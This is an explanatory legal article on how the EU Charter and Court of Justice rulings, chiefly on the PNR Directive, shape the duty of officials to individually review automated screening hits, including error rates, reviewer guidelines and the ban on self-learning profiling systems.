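# What EU fundamental-rights law requires when a person reviews an automated decision

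## Which EU rules require a person to check an automated result?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires airlines that fly into or out of the EU to send their booking data to a Passenger Information Unit (PIU). Every Member State has such a unit, which is part of the police or another crime-fighting authority. The directive is usually called the PNR Directive, after the "passenger name record" that an airline creates for each booking. Airlines send the data one or two days before departure and again once everyone has boarded. The unit's computers then screen the passengers before the plane lands.

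Suppose a woman books a flight from Casablanca to Brussels, and the Belgian unit's computer links her name to someone wanted by police in another Member State. This is a hit, a positive result of automated processing, and an officer at the unit has to decide whether to forward or dismiss it. The airline passes on only what it collected for its own business, so the booking may contain a name and a payment card but no date of birth. The name could also be misspelt, since airlines' reservation data are often unverified, as Irion (2022) points out in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. The hit could well be a false positive, a hit on someone who isn't the wanted person or doesn't pose the suspected risk. Border police may be waiting for the woman at the gate if the officer forwards the hit, but a wanted person may walk through if the officer dismisses it.

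The directive requires a person to examine the hit by non-automated means before anyone acts on it, and "individual review" here means this examination of a single hit. Other EU laws contain similar duties, but in most of them the legislature wrote very little about how the person must check. So the officer, and later perhaps the woman's lawyer, will want to know what the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) and the rulings of the Court of Justice in Luxembourg (the Court) add.

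### A ban on machine decisions and a duty to verify

The oldest of these rules dates from 1995 and gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer takes alone. It is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which bans organisations from taking decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "based solely on automated processing". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, traces the ban to a fear that full automation would harm human dignity and let officials abdicate responsibility. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In these cases, the person can generally demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the outcome.

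The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, sets separate rules for how police and other crime-fighting authorities handle personal data. Its Article 11 requires Member States to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, which must include the right to obtain human intervention. The GDPR's ban does not include the word "adverse", and Palmiotto concludes, following earlier work by Veale and Binns, that it also covers favourable decisions, such as a residence permit granted entirely by computer. It is not always obvious which of the two laws applies at the border, where an official may be assessing a migration risk and a security risk in the same file.

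An organisation can easily avoid a ban like this by putting a person somewhere in the process and arguing that the decision is no longer solely automated. Britain's Home Office made roughly this argument about a tool it used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Applicants rated as higher risk got more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office answered, as quoted by Palmiotto, that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool.

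The person's involvement must be meaningful, so a token signature is not enough. Once a person is meaningfully involved, Article 22 no longer applies, and the GDPR sets no separate standard for how well that person must check the result. Yet *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) observes that many of the risks are much the same whether a decision is fully or partly automated, since people may simply follow the computer's advice.

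Under Article 6(5) of the PNR Directive, the passenger information unit must individually review every positive match, whether or not the passenger complains or even finds out. Under Article 6(6), the unit may only pass data to the police case by case, and only after a person has reviewed the match. The police may not then take a decision that harms the passenger "only by reason of the automated processing of PNR data". If the review clears the passenger, the unit may store that negative result for as long as it holds the booking data, to avoid repeating the same false match on the passenger's next trip.

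Two other screening systems work similarly. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is meant to screen travellers who need no visa. The ETIAS Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), requires officials in a national unit to process an application by hand whenever the automated check produces a hit. An application without a hit is approved automatically. ETIAS is not yet running, and in October Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that it still had no launch date. The Visa Information System (VIS) stores visa applications and, under rules from 2021, will also screen them. According to Palmiotto, a caseworker handles every VIS application, whether or not there is a hit.

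The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, and requires the organisations that use these systems to appoint suitable people to do it. Those people must supervise the system but generally do not have to verify each result. The Act also applies only to AI, and a plain comparison of names against a database may not count as AI.

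| Rule | Operative words | Who checks | What they check | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No decision "based solely on automated processing" | A person able to change the outcome | The decision | Before it takes effect; under an exception, afterwards and on request |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | The same, for decisions with an "adverse legal effect" or a significant effect | A person at the authority responsible for the data | The decision | As above, where a law authorises an exception |
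| PNR Directive, Article 6(5) and (6) | Every match "individually reviewed by non-automated means" | The Passenger Information Unit | Each hit | Before the unit informs the police |
| ETIAS Regulation, Article 26 | An application with a hit "shall be processed manually" | The ETIAS National Unit of the responsible state | The application and its hits | Before the unit issues or refuses the authorisation |
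| VIS Regulation, Article 9c | Manual processing, in Palmiotto's summary | The visa authority | Every application | Before the visa decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" | People whom the user organisation appoints | The working of the system | While the system is in use |

The rule in the first row may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including a change to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the Member States appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Member States agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training,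 weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to have its own in February. The two sides can negotiate only after that, so the existing Article 22 still applies for now.

### What the Charter protects

The Charter outranks all the rules in the table because they are ordinary legislation, while it has the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties. If a directive conflicts with the Charter, the Court can strike the directive down or interpret it narrowly enough to remove the conflict. The Court interpreted the PNR Directive narrowly in 2022, in a case that the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains started. The title of Irion's commentary describes this as a repair.

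Four Charter rights are at stake for the woman on the Brussels flight. Article 7 protects her private life and Article 8 her personal data. The screening interferes with both even before there is a hit, because it covers everyone. The Court described the system as a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic", and called the interference serious. Such interference can still be lawful if it is proportionate to its aim. Article 21 prohibits discrimination, which is relevant if the computer selects passengers by features that correlate with ethnic origin. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court, but she will struggle to use it if nobody can tell her why the police stopped her.

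Individual review helps protect each of these. According to Irion, the Court expects it to minimise the number of innocent people the system wrongly identifies, prevent harmful decisions based solely on automated results, and catch discriminatory results. The Court knew that the screening produced a "fairly substantial number" of false positives, and it allowed the system largely because people would check the hits. It seems a modest inference that if officers accept hits without checking them properly, the interference with Articles 7 and 8 is larger than the one the Court approved.

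Article 41 of the Charter, on the right to good administration, is addressed only to the EU's own institutions and bodies. It requires them to handle people's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It also gives people the right to be heard before an unfavourable decision, to see their file and to be given reasons, which could supply standards for review. Article 41 binds the ETIAS Central Unit, which sits within the EU border agency Frontex, but not the Belgian officer. The Court confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014) that it does not bind national authorities.

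However, the requirements of good administration can still bind the officer. In *H.N.* (2014) the Court held that Article 41 reflects a general principle of EU law, and that national authorities must respect those requirements when they implement EU law. The principle is older than the Charter. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a dispute over the customs duty on an electron microscope, the Court described a duty to examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case. The case did not concern automated hits, but that duty describes well what a reviewer should do. A lawyer in Brussels would therefore cite the general principle, with Article 41 as a guide to its content.

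The Charter as a whole has a similar limit. Under Article 51, it binds Member States only when they implement EU law. The Court has interpreted this broadly since *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), requiring only that the national measure fall within the scope of EU law. The Charter therefore clearly applies to the Belgian officer, who works under a statute implementing the PNR Directive, and to an official who handles an ETIAS or VIS hit. It also applies to some systems that Member States create themselves, because the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive cover most of what national authorities do with personal data. It generally does not apply to an intelligence service that screens people with its own means, purely for national security.

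### Matching against records and matching against a profile

The woman's hit came from a record. Under Article 6(3) of the PNR Directive, the unit may compare booking data with databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. One example is the Schengen Information System (SIS), in which European countries share such alerts. The Court has limited the unit to databases of this type. Irion reads this limit as excluding databases that intelligence agencies run for other purposes.

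The same article allows a second method, in which the computer checks bookings against a risk profile made up of "pre-determined criteria". This method can flag a passenger no authority has heard of. The criteria might describe a ticket bought in cash the day before departure, on a roundabout route, with no luggage. ETIAS and VIS will also use risk profiles, under the name "specific risk indicators". The PNR Directive requires the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and prohibits basing them on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The Court has extended this prohibition to indirect discrimination, so it also covers criteria that look neutral but stand in for ethnic origin.

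The two methods go wrong in different ways, so the reviewer has different things to check. When the system matches someone to a record, the reviewer first checks whether that person is the one in the alert. A date of birth, a passport number or a photograph may settle this within minutes. The reviewer then checks whether the alert is still valid, since an accurate match can lead to an entry that somebody forgot to delete. On both points, the reviewer can ask the authority that entered the data, which presumably knows why it did so.

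A profile hit seldom picks out the wrong person. The passenger did pay cash and is flying by an unusual route. The officer has to judge whether this is suspicious, without a file to open or a colleague abroad who knows the case. Most people who fit such a profile will have ordinary reasons. "Individual review" thus covers two rather different tasks, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for the other.

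Under the ETIAS Regulation, the national unit must refuse a travel authorisation if a hit shows that the applicant is under an SIS alert refusing entry, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the match is correct. If the hit comes from a risk indicator, the unit may never decide automatically based on the hit and must assess the risk individually "in all cases".

### What the legislation leaves open

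These rules give the officer in Brussels little help. Under Article 6(5) of the PNR Directive, the purpose of the review is to verify whether the police need to act under national law, but the article contains no criteria for deciding that. Article 4 allows police forces and other competent authorities to second staff to the unit and requires the state to give it adequate resources. It does not specify what those staff should know or how they should learn it. The provisions on review also don't require the officer to contact whoever entered the alert.

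The ETIAS Regulation is more detailed. When a hit comes from a record, the Central Unit must tell the national unit which Member State supplied the data, or whether Europol (the EU's police agency) did. The Regulation also sets out a procedure for consulting other Member States and requires the official who assesses the risk to record the reasons for the decision. But neither its article on manual processing nor the PNR Directive has a rule for an official who has made every check and still cannot tell whether the hit is right.

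Gaps like these leave much to each officer's habits. One officer may forward every hit that can't be ruled out, while another forwards only those that can be confirmed, and both could say that they had reviewed each match individually. The Court's 2022 ruling has not cleared this up everywhere. Almost three years later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, still found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts throughout the Member States" in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025).

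Four requirements might fill the gap. The first is written guidelines, so that the outcome does not depend on who is on shift. The second is training for reviewers. The third is to consult the authority that supplied the data before acting on it, which makes sense for records but much less for profiles. The fourth is a rule for doubts that nobody can resolve, for example that an unconfirmed hit may not count against the traveller.

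All four seem sensible, but whether EU law already requires them depends on the legal basis for each. When the Court interprets a provision, its ruling binds every authority that applies that provision. Legislation binds only within its own field, so a training duty in the AI Act doesn't protect a passenger whose hit came from a system that isn't AI. An inference from comparable cases may be persuasive, but until the Court adopts it, a government can argue the opposite.

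## Why would proportionality require rules for the reviewer?

The Charter doesn't mention reviewers, guidelines or training, so a lawyer who wants to derive any of the four requirements from it has to start with Article 52(1), which sets the conditions under which a law may limit a Charter right. The screening of the woman's booking limits her rights to private life and data protection, so the rules behind it must meet those conditions. The argument for reviewer standards is that the rules can't meet them if officers may check hits however they like.

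### The test in Article 52(1)

In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) applied the whole test to a draft agreement for sending PNR data from the EU to Canada. The European Parliament had asked whether the agreement was compatible with the Charter.

A limitation on a right must be "provided for by law", meaning that the legal basis must itself define how far the interference goes (paragraph 139). It must also respect the essence of the right, so it can't remove the right entirely. The Canadian agreement met this second requirement because booking data reveal only certain aspects of private life, mostly concerning air travel, and because the agreement restricted what Canada could use the data for (paragraph 150).

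The limitation must then have a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it. The aim of fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify even serious interferences (paragraph 149). Suitability is a fairly low bar. The Commission told the Court that processing PNR data had helped Canada arrest 178 people among the 28 million who flew between the EU and Canada in one year, and the Court considered this enough to show suitability (paragraphs 152 and 153).

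A suitable tool doesn't have to be very accurate either. In *Schwarz* (2013) a German man refused to give fingerprints for his passport. The Court conceded that fingerprint checks are not wholly reliable but still upheld the requirement. One reason, according to the Court's fact sheet *Protection of Personal Data* (2021), was that border guards do not automatically turn away a traveller whose prints fail to match, but carry out a more detailed check.

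Necessity is harder to satisfy. For privacy and data protection, the Court requires strict necessity, which means a law may limit these rights only as far as its aim strictly requires. A law fails this test if something less intrusive would work as well, but the Court also applies the test to how laws are written. Under paragraph 141 of Opinion 1/15, legislation must contain clear and precise rules on the scope and application of the measure, along with minimum safeguards, so that people have "sufficient guarantees" against abuse. A vague law can fail this requirement even if officials apply it sensibly, because it does not confine them to what is necessary.

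Finally, the legislature must strike a fair balance between the aim and the harm to the people affected. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), farmers objected to EU rules that put their names and the subsidies they received on a public website. The Court accepted that taxpayers have a right to know where the money goes, but it annulled the rules for individual farmers because they applied regardless of how much aid a person received, how often or for how long. As in many of its judgments, the Court considered balance and necessity together.

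### How the Court arrived at human review

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an entire 2006 directive because it lacked clear rules. The directive made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years so that the authorities could consult them. The Court held that such a law needs clear and precise rules (paragraph 54), and that the need for safeguards is greater where computers process the data automatically and there is a significant risk of unlawful access (paragraph 55). The directive set no objective criterion to limit the authorities' access to the data or later use of them (paragraph 60). According to Just Security, a law and policy website, it also lacked specific rules adapted to the quantity and sensitivity of the data (paragraph 66). The Court treated the missing safeguards as a defect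 in the legislation itself, though it did not require anyone to review a computer's results.

The Court turned to human review three years later, in Opinion 1/15. It reasoned that Canada's computers would analyse unverified data using pre-established models, so the analysis would necessarily have some margin of error (paragraph 169). Article 15 of the draft agreement only prohibited Canada from taking seriously harmful decisions "solely on the basis of automated processing". The Court derived from this ban a duty to have a person individually re-examine "any positive result" by non-automated means before the authorities take a measure against a passenger (paragraph 173).

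The same paragraph adds that the measure may not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result. The phrase is a little ambiguous, since a result could be decisive without being the only ground. But an officer who forwards a hit merely because the computer produced it seems to break the rule on any reading. So even the bare duty to review requires the officer to have a reason of their own.

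*La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case that a French digital rights group of that name helped bring, makes it difficult to read this as only an interpretation of one clause in one agreement. French law let the government order telecoms companies to run algorithms over their customers' traffic and location data in search of terrorist threats. The Charter applied even though intelligence services wanted the results, because the law made private companies do the work, and EU law governs how they handle such data.

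The Court allowed this only for a limited period and in the face of a serious threat to national security. In paragraph 182 it repeated the duty from Opinion 1/15 for the same reason. Because the analysis has a margin of error, a person must re-examine each positive result before, for example, the authorities start collecting someone's data in real time. The EU directive at issue, on privacy in electronic communications, has no clause about automated decisions or human review, so the duty seems to come from proportionality itself.

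The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) added a different reason. It concerned Hadopi, a French agency that acted against illegal file sharing. Copyright holders sent Hadopi the internet addresses of suspected sharers, and the agency obtained the subscribers' names from their internet providers. It warned people twice and could refer them to a prosecutor the third time. At that third stage, the Court required Hadopi to get approval from a court or an independent body before linking a subscriber's name to the titles of the shared works, because those titles can reveal a good deal about someone's private life.

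The French government suggested that a computer could do this check, because it would only involve confirming that the file was complete. The Court disagreed, holding that a natural person must balance the needs of the investigation against the rights of the person concerned (paragraphs 147 to 151). On this reasoning, even a computer that never made a factual mistake could not replace the human. In the Hadopi case, though, the reviewer decides whether an agency may link two sets of data, which is not quite the individual review done by the officer in Brussels, who checks whether a hit is right.

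### From a duty to review to a duty to set standards

None of these four rulings prescribes how the person should review a hit. The argument that the law must do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated processing makes mistakes.
2. Individual review keeps the resulting interference within what is strictly necessary.
3. A review without standards cannot do this reliably.
4. The law must therefore supply standards for the review.

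The Commission and the French government admitted at the hearing on the Canadian agreement that automated processing makes mistakes, and the Court added that the margin of error "appears to be significant" (paragraph 170). Even a small error rate matters when the people sought are so rare. The 178 arrests amount to about one for every 157,000 travellers. A tool that caught all 178 and wrongly flagged only one innocent traveller in a thousand would produce about 28,000 false positives, and more than 99% of its hits would be wrong. Real error rates vary a lot, and a match on a passport number is much more reliable than a match on a common surname, but the Court did not exempt the more reliable kinds of hit from re-examination.

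The claim about individual review is too strong, because review is one safeguard among several. Opinion 1/15 also called for specific and reliable criteria, up-to-date databases and periodic checks of both (paragraphs 172 and 174). Review also does not help passengers whose automated screening produces no hit. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* observes that the Court weighed an individual's rights against border security, when it could have weighed everyone's right to be free of automated screening. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument, namely that the interference would exceed what is strictly necessary if nobody reviewed the hits. The Court's insistence on re-examination in both 2017 and 2020 supports this claim.

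The claim that a review needs standards is the most open to attack, because officials in many fields use their judgement without a manual. A conscientious officer with a passport number and a photograph will probably spot a mistaken identity without one. A profile hit is harder to review this way because the match itself is usually correct, so the officer has no error to find unless there is some standard for what counts as suspicious.

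For matches against records, the best support for rules on the reviewer is probably the Court's phrase "sufficient guarantees". A passenger whose treatment depends on who is on duty has no such guarantee. The Court does not keep honest mistakes strictly apart from abuse, though a critic could argue that it was writing only about guarantees against abuse. In the Hadopi case, the Court gave false positives and the misuse of data together as reasons why an independent body must regularly check the agency's system (paragraph 156).

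Even if the premises hold, it is unclear what kind of law must contain the standards. The Court requires legislation to contain clear and precise rules, which suggests that a directive or statute should set at least the basics, such as who reviews, before which step, and what question the reviewer must answer. But it would be odd to expect a directive to list every detail an officer should compare, and published instructions could cover those. This division between legislation and instructions is an inference from the general case law, since no ruling up to 2020 makes it.

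### What a government could reply

The PNR Directive says only "individually reviewed", and a government could argue that the legislature would have asked for guidelines if it had wanted them. The usual answer is that the Charter outranks the directive, and that after *Digital Rights Ireland* a gap in the safeguards counts against a law. The Court has also held that legislation must lay down "substantive and procedural conditions" for authorities' use of data, not just name the purposes (paragraph 192 of Opinion 1/15).

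Opinion 1/15 also gives the government some support. The Court examined the Canadian agreement closely enough to object to the word "etc." in a list of booking data (paragraph 157), yet it did not object that Article 15 left the reviewer without instructions. It did not raise the point in 2020 either. This silence isn't strong evidence, because a court may not consider a question nobody has argued. But it meant that until the Court addressed the reviewer's task in *Ligue des droits humains* in 2022, a lawyer could argue for standards only by inference.

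Another reply is that procedural autonomy lets Belgium decide how its officers review hits. Where EU law sets no procedure, each Member State may choose its own, provided that it treats claims under EU law no less favourably than similar national claims and doesn't make EU rights excessively difficult to exercise.

I think this reply is only partly right. The 2006 directive on communications records had also left the procedures and conditions for access to the Member States, and the Court treated this as part of the problem. The Hadopi case supports the same conclusion. The French court that referred it had warned that prior review was "nearly impracticable" at such volumes, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. The Court confined the review to the third stage, partly to keep the procedure workable (paragraph 144), but did not let France automate it. Autonomy therefore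 seems to let Belgium and France adopt different standards, but not go without standards altogether.

### Does the duty reach tax and welfare offices?

The most serious objection is that these cases concern mass surveillance, mostly for national security or against serious crime. A tax office that uses software to choose which shops to audit does something more ordinary. The strict necessity test clearly extends to ordinary administration, since *Schecke* was about farm subsidies and *Schwarz* about passports. It is less certain whether the duty of individual re-examination extends as far.

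The Hadopi ruling partly supports this argument, because the case could involve nothing worse than a minor offence, failing to prevent others from using one's internet connection for piracy. But lawyers can disagree about when the ruling requires human review. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) complains that, outside repeat and "atypical" cases, the Court lets the agency identify people automatically and on a massive scale. The formal ruling requires non-automated review only for repeat cases. In paragraph 155, however, the Court described the agency's largely automated handling of incoming reports and added, without mentioning the third stage, that human checks must accompany such processing.

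Two national courts have dealt with automated risk analysis in tax and welfare. The Slovak Constitutional Court's 2021 eKasa ruling concerned a law that required shops to send every receipt to a central database in real time. The tax authority combined the receipts with other data to produce a list of risky businesses, which its staff used to decide whom to inspect. Husovec reports in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* that the law did not mention this use and so offered no safeguards for it.

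The Slovak court considered it irrelevant that the tax authority's software did not decide whom to inspect (§130). Assessing a person automatically is an interference in itself, and parliament must authorise it. One of the court's reasons was that an official will often correct the computer's result too uncritically or not at all (§123). It required transparency, protection for the individual and independent supervision of the whole system. It also held that if the system has weak or blind spots, the officials who work with it must be "demonstrably aware" of them (§137). This comes close to a standard for the reviewer and supports the claim that human involvement alone is not enough.

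However, the ruling is based on the Slovak Constitution. The court cited Opinion 1/15 to support treating automated assessment as a separate interference and requiring reliable criteria and databases. It also noted that the GDPR lets Member States set stricter rules for public authorities (§140). eKasa shows that a court can apply the reasoning about air passengers to shop receipts, but the ruling does not bind anyone outside Slovakia.

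A year earlier, a Dutch court had ruled on SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government had neither published the risk model nor shown it to the judges, so they could not establish exactly how SyRI worked. The court called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in a passage quoted by the Dutch legal blogger Bouter (2020).

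SyRI therefore rests on the Convention and not directly on the Charter, although the court used GDPR principles to interpret Article 8 of the Convention, as ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations, explains. Its reasoning may still apply to the Charter more easily than eKasa's, because Article 52(3) of the Charter makes the Convention's protection a minimum for the corresponding Charter rights. But SyRI is the judgment of a single district court, which based its decision on secrecy and the lack of safeguards, not on how officials should check a risk report.

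The question remains a practical one in Slovakia. Jancat's *Automation of processes* reports that the legislature has stayed passive on automated decisions in administrative proceedings, while the tax administration uses a machine-learning tool, AIS-R, to assess the risk of VAT fraud. The Charter applies to this use, since *Åkerberg Fransson* was itself a case about VAT penalties. A sole trader whom the tool wrongly flags could therefore invoke Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter as well as the Slovak Constitution. But to argue that an official must individually review the result, the trader would have to draw an analogy from the rulings on air passengers and telecoms data.

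## What guidelines did the Court demand in the air-passenger case?

On 21 June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court held that Member States must give clear rules to the people who review hits. The case came from Belgium, where a law of December 2016 implemented the PNR Directive. The law also covered trains, buses and flights within the EU, and it let the passenger unit process data for the intelligence services. In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations challenge a statute directly, so the group didn't need to find a passenger whom the police had wrongly stopped.

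This history may explain why the ruling firmly requires review but is vague about how to do it. The judges had no actual hit or officer's mistake to analyse. None of the Belgian court's ten questions was about how an officer should check a hit. The Court discussed review while answering a question about whether screening every passenger, suspected or not, was compatible with the Charter.

In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the screening is compatible with fundamental rights if the authorities read the directive narrowly. The Court adopted this narrow reading to keep the directive valid (paragraph 86), and the rules for reviewers come from it.

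### From hit to match

The Court used different names for the results of the two steps in pre-flight screening (paragraph 177). The computer produces a "hit", which becomes a "match" only if the officer's review shows that the police need to act on it under national law. The result for the woman on the flight from Casablanca is so far only a hit.

The officer must establish more than the woman's identity before confirming the hit as a match. The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, and "serious" means an offence listed in its annex that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. A country may set a maximum that high for a fairly ordinary crime, so the Court told Member States to keep ordinary crime out of the system (paragraphs 151 and 152). The offence must also have an objective link with air travel, and Member States must ensure this at several points, including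 during individual review (paragraph 157). The officer may therefore have to dismiss a hit even though the woman is the person in the alert, for example if the alert concerns a minor theft. The link with air travel can be indirect, and flying to escape prosecution is enough (paragraph 156), so this requirement will seldom help someone on the run.

The officer must also look for discriminatory results. Both duties apply to matches against records as well as to profile hits (paragraph 203). The unit may not forward a hit if the review yields no reasonable suspicion (paragraph 204). The Court asked officers to find false positives "as much as possible", so an officer who misses one hasn't necessarily broken the rule.

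### How many hits were wrong?

According to the Court, at least five out of six people whom the computers flagged in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to be false positives (paragraph 106). The Court took this from a working document on the directive's first two years (European Commission, 2020). The document doesn't contain the figure, but it can be calculated from the percentages there.

| Year | Passengers flagged by computer | Passengers left after review | Share of hits dropped |
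|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

Five out of six is 83.3%, so the Court's figure is right for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even the most favourable rounding of the 2019 percentages gives only 82.4%. "About five out of six" would have been accurate, and the Court's reasoning doesn't depend on the difference.

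These percentages count the hits that reviewers dropped, which were not always mistakes by the computer. Some Member States tell their units to hold back hits for offences outside the directive, even if the computer found the right person. Some of the hits that reviewers forwarded were also wrong. The European Commission found that in some Member States the police gave the unit little feedback on the outcomes of cases, citing confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. The percentages therefore rely on the reviewers' decisions to measure the computer's errors, and they can't show how often the reviewers were wrong. The Commission also warned that the national statistics were not standardised and therefore "not amenable to hard quantitative analysis".

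The Court didn't think the errors made the system unsuitable, since the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk (paragraph 123). But it added that suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly (paragraph 124). In Opinion 1/15, the suitability part of the proportionality test had been easy to meet. After paragraph 124, a country whose officers confirm nearly everything the screening flags might fail it.

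How many innocent people are sent to the police depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. At the 2019 rate, a million passengers produce roughly 6,000 hits. Suppose 5,000 are false and 1,000 are true. If the reviewers confirm all the true hits and 10% of the false ones, they send 1,500 people to the police, including 500 who are innocent. They have decided 5,500 of the 6,000 cases correctly, or about 92%, but a third of the people they sent are innocent. To get that share below a tenth, they could wrongly confirm only about 2% of the false hits.

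Suppose one officer in the unit confirms 2% of false hits and a colleague confirms 20%. An innocent passenger is then ten times as likely to face a police check on the colleague's shift.

The Court cut the general storage period for booking data from five years to six months. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the authorities may still keep data for the full five years if they have established a connection between the passenger and terrorism or serious crime. EDRi objects that they can find such a connection by mining everyone's data. If a confirmed hit counts as a connection, wrong confirmations would keep some of the 500 innocent people in the database for years.

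### The five demands on review

Most of the Court's demands on the review are in paragraphs 205 to 208, and an earlier one, about resources, is in paragraph 180. For some, the Court cited a provision of the directive or a recital (one of the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law). For others, it relied on the error figures or on the Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule.

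| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | What the Court relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | The Member State, by implication | Provide enough staff and equipment for review | The Advocate General's opinion |
| 205 | The Member State | Lay down clear and precise rules to guide and support reviewers | Article 6(5) and (6), with recitals 20 and 22 |
| 206 | The unit, with the Member State ensuring it | Set objective criteria for checking hits and for detecting discrimination | The number of false positives |
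| 207 | The unit, with the Member State ensuring it | Document all processing, including the review | Article 13(5), with recital 37 |
| 208 | The police and other authorities that receive the result | Consider the reviewer's result and prefer it "where applicable" | Article 7(6) |

The rules in paragraph 205 must secure the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, and in particular must guarantee "a uniform administrative practice within the PIU". This requirement settles a point that earlier case law had only implied: a government can't let an air passenger's treatment depend on each officer's habits. But the requirement applies only within each PIU, so the Belgian and French units may still follow different rules as long as each is consistent.

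Before the ruling, Member States had mostly made sure that a review took place. The European Commission reported in 2020 that all of them had transposed the duty to verify hits, and that the practical measures included the computer system's design and internal procedures that made a manual check compulsory. One such measure would be a system that won't forward a hit until an officer has clicked "confirmed". This ensures that somebody looks at the hit but doesn't help them decide whether to confirm it.

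In paragraph 206, the Court went further and asked for criteria that officers can use to verify "whether and to what extent" a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a relevant offence. It gave no examples. For a match against a record, the criteria could specify how many details must agree besides the name, what to do if the booking contains no date of birth, how to confirm that the alert is still in force, and which offences fall outside the directive. Under such criteria, a name and a payment card alone would presumably not be enough in the Casablanca case, or would be enough only if the name was rare and the card linked her to the alert.

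A profile hit needs different criteria. National authorities told the Commission that one risk indicator is luggage that doesn't fit the destination and length of stay. A list of facts that make this more or less suspicious, such as earlier trips on the same route or a family booking, would help an officer review the hit. The Court required risk profiles to take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances (paragraph 200), so the reviewer should presumably have to consider both too.

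In addition to checking individual passengers, the officer must be able to check the screening itself for discrimination, including the profiles and databases behind it.

The documentation under paragraph 207 is meant to verify that the processing was lawful and to let the unit monitor itself. When the Commission reviewed national logging rules, three Member States had not correctly transposed the requirements on what the logs must record, and one had not transposed the duty to make them available to the supervisory authority. Even a complete log may show only who confirmed a hit and when, not whether the officer applied the criteria. The record therefore probably has to include the reason for the decision, although the Court didn't say so explicitly.

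Paragraph 208 requires the police who receive the result to take the individual review into consideration and, "where applicable", give it preference over the automated result. In the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, Biltgen (2024), one of the judges in the case, left out this qualification and said that the human result must be given preference. The difference is probably small. If the officer rejects a hit, the unit doesn't forward it, so the police have no results to compare. The rule matters when the officer confirms a hit only in part, for example by writing that the name and nationality agree but the date of birth is missing. The police should then act on that cautious note rather than the automated match. A judge's speech can help explain a ruling but doesn't change it, so the wording with "where applicable" is binding.

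The demand for resources in paragraph 180 covers the unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority. A country that screens 50 million passengers a year would get about 295,000 hits at the 2019 rate. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 49,000 hours, or the work of about 30 full-time officers. Some units had told the European Commission that they lacked the people and technology to assess data for other Member States as well as their own. A government that wrote good criteria but gave officers only 30 seconds per hit would not meet the Court's demand.

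### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The Court also ruled out producing profile hits with self-learning artificial intelligence systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review" (paragraph 194). Its first reason was that the directive's wording allows the unit to compare bookings only with "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that the software keeps adjusting by itself have not been determined in advance.

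The Court's second reason was that such technology is opaque. It might be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, and the Court feared that this would make individual review redundant (paragraph 195). The opacity could also deprive the passenger of an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, especially if she wanted to show that the result was discriminatory. The Advocate General had already argued that human review can be effective only if it is possible to understand how the hit came about, according to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*.

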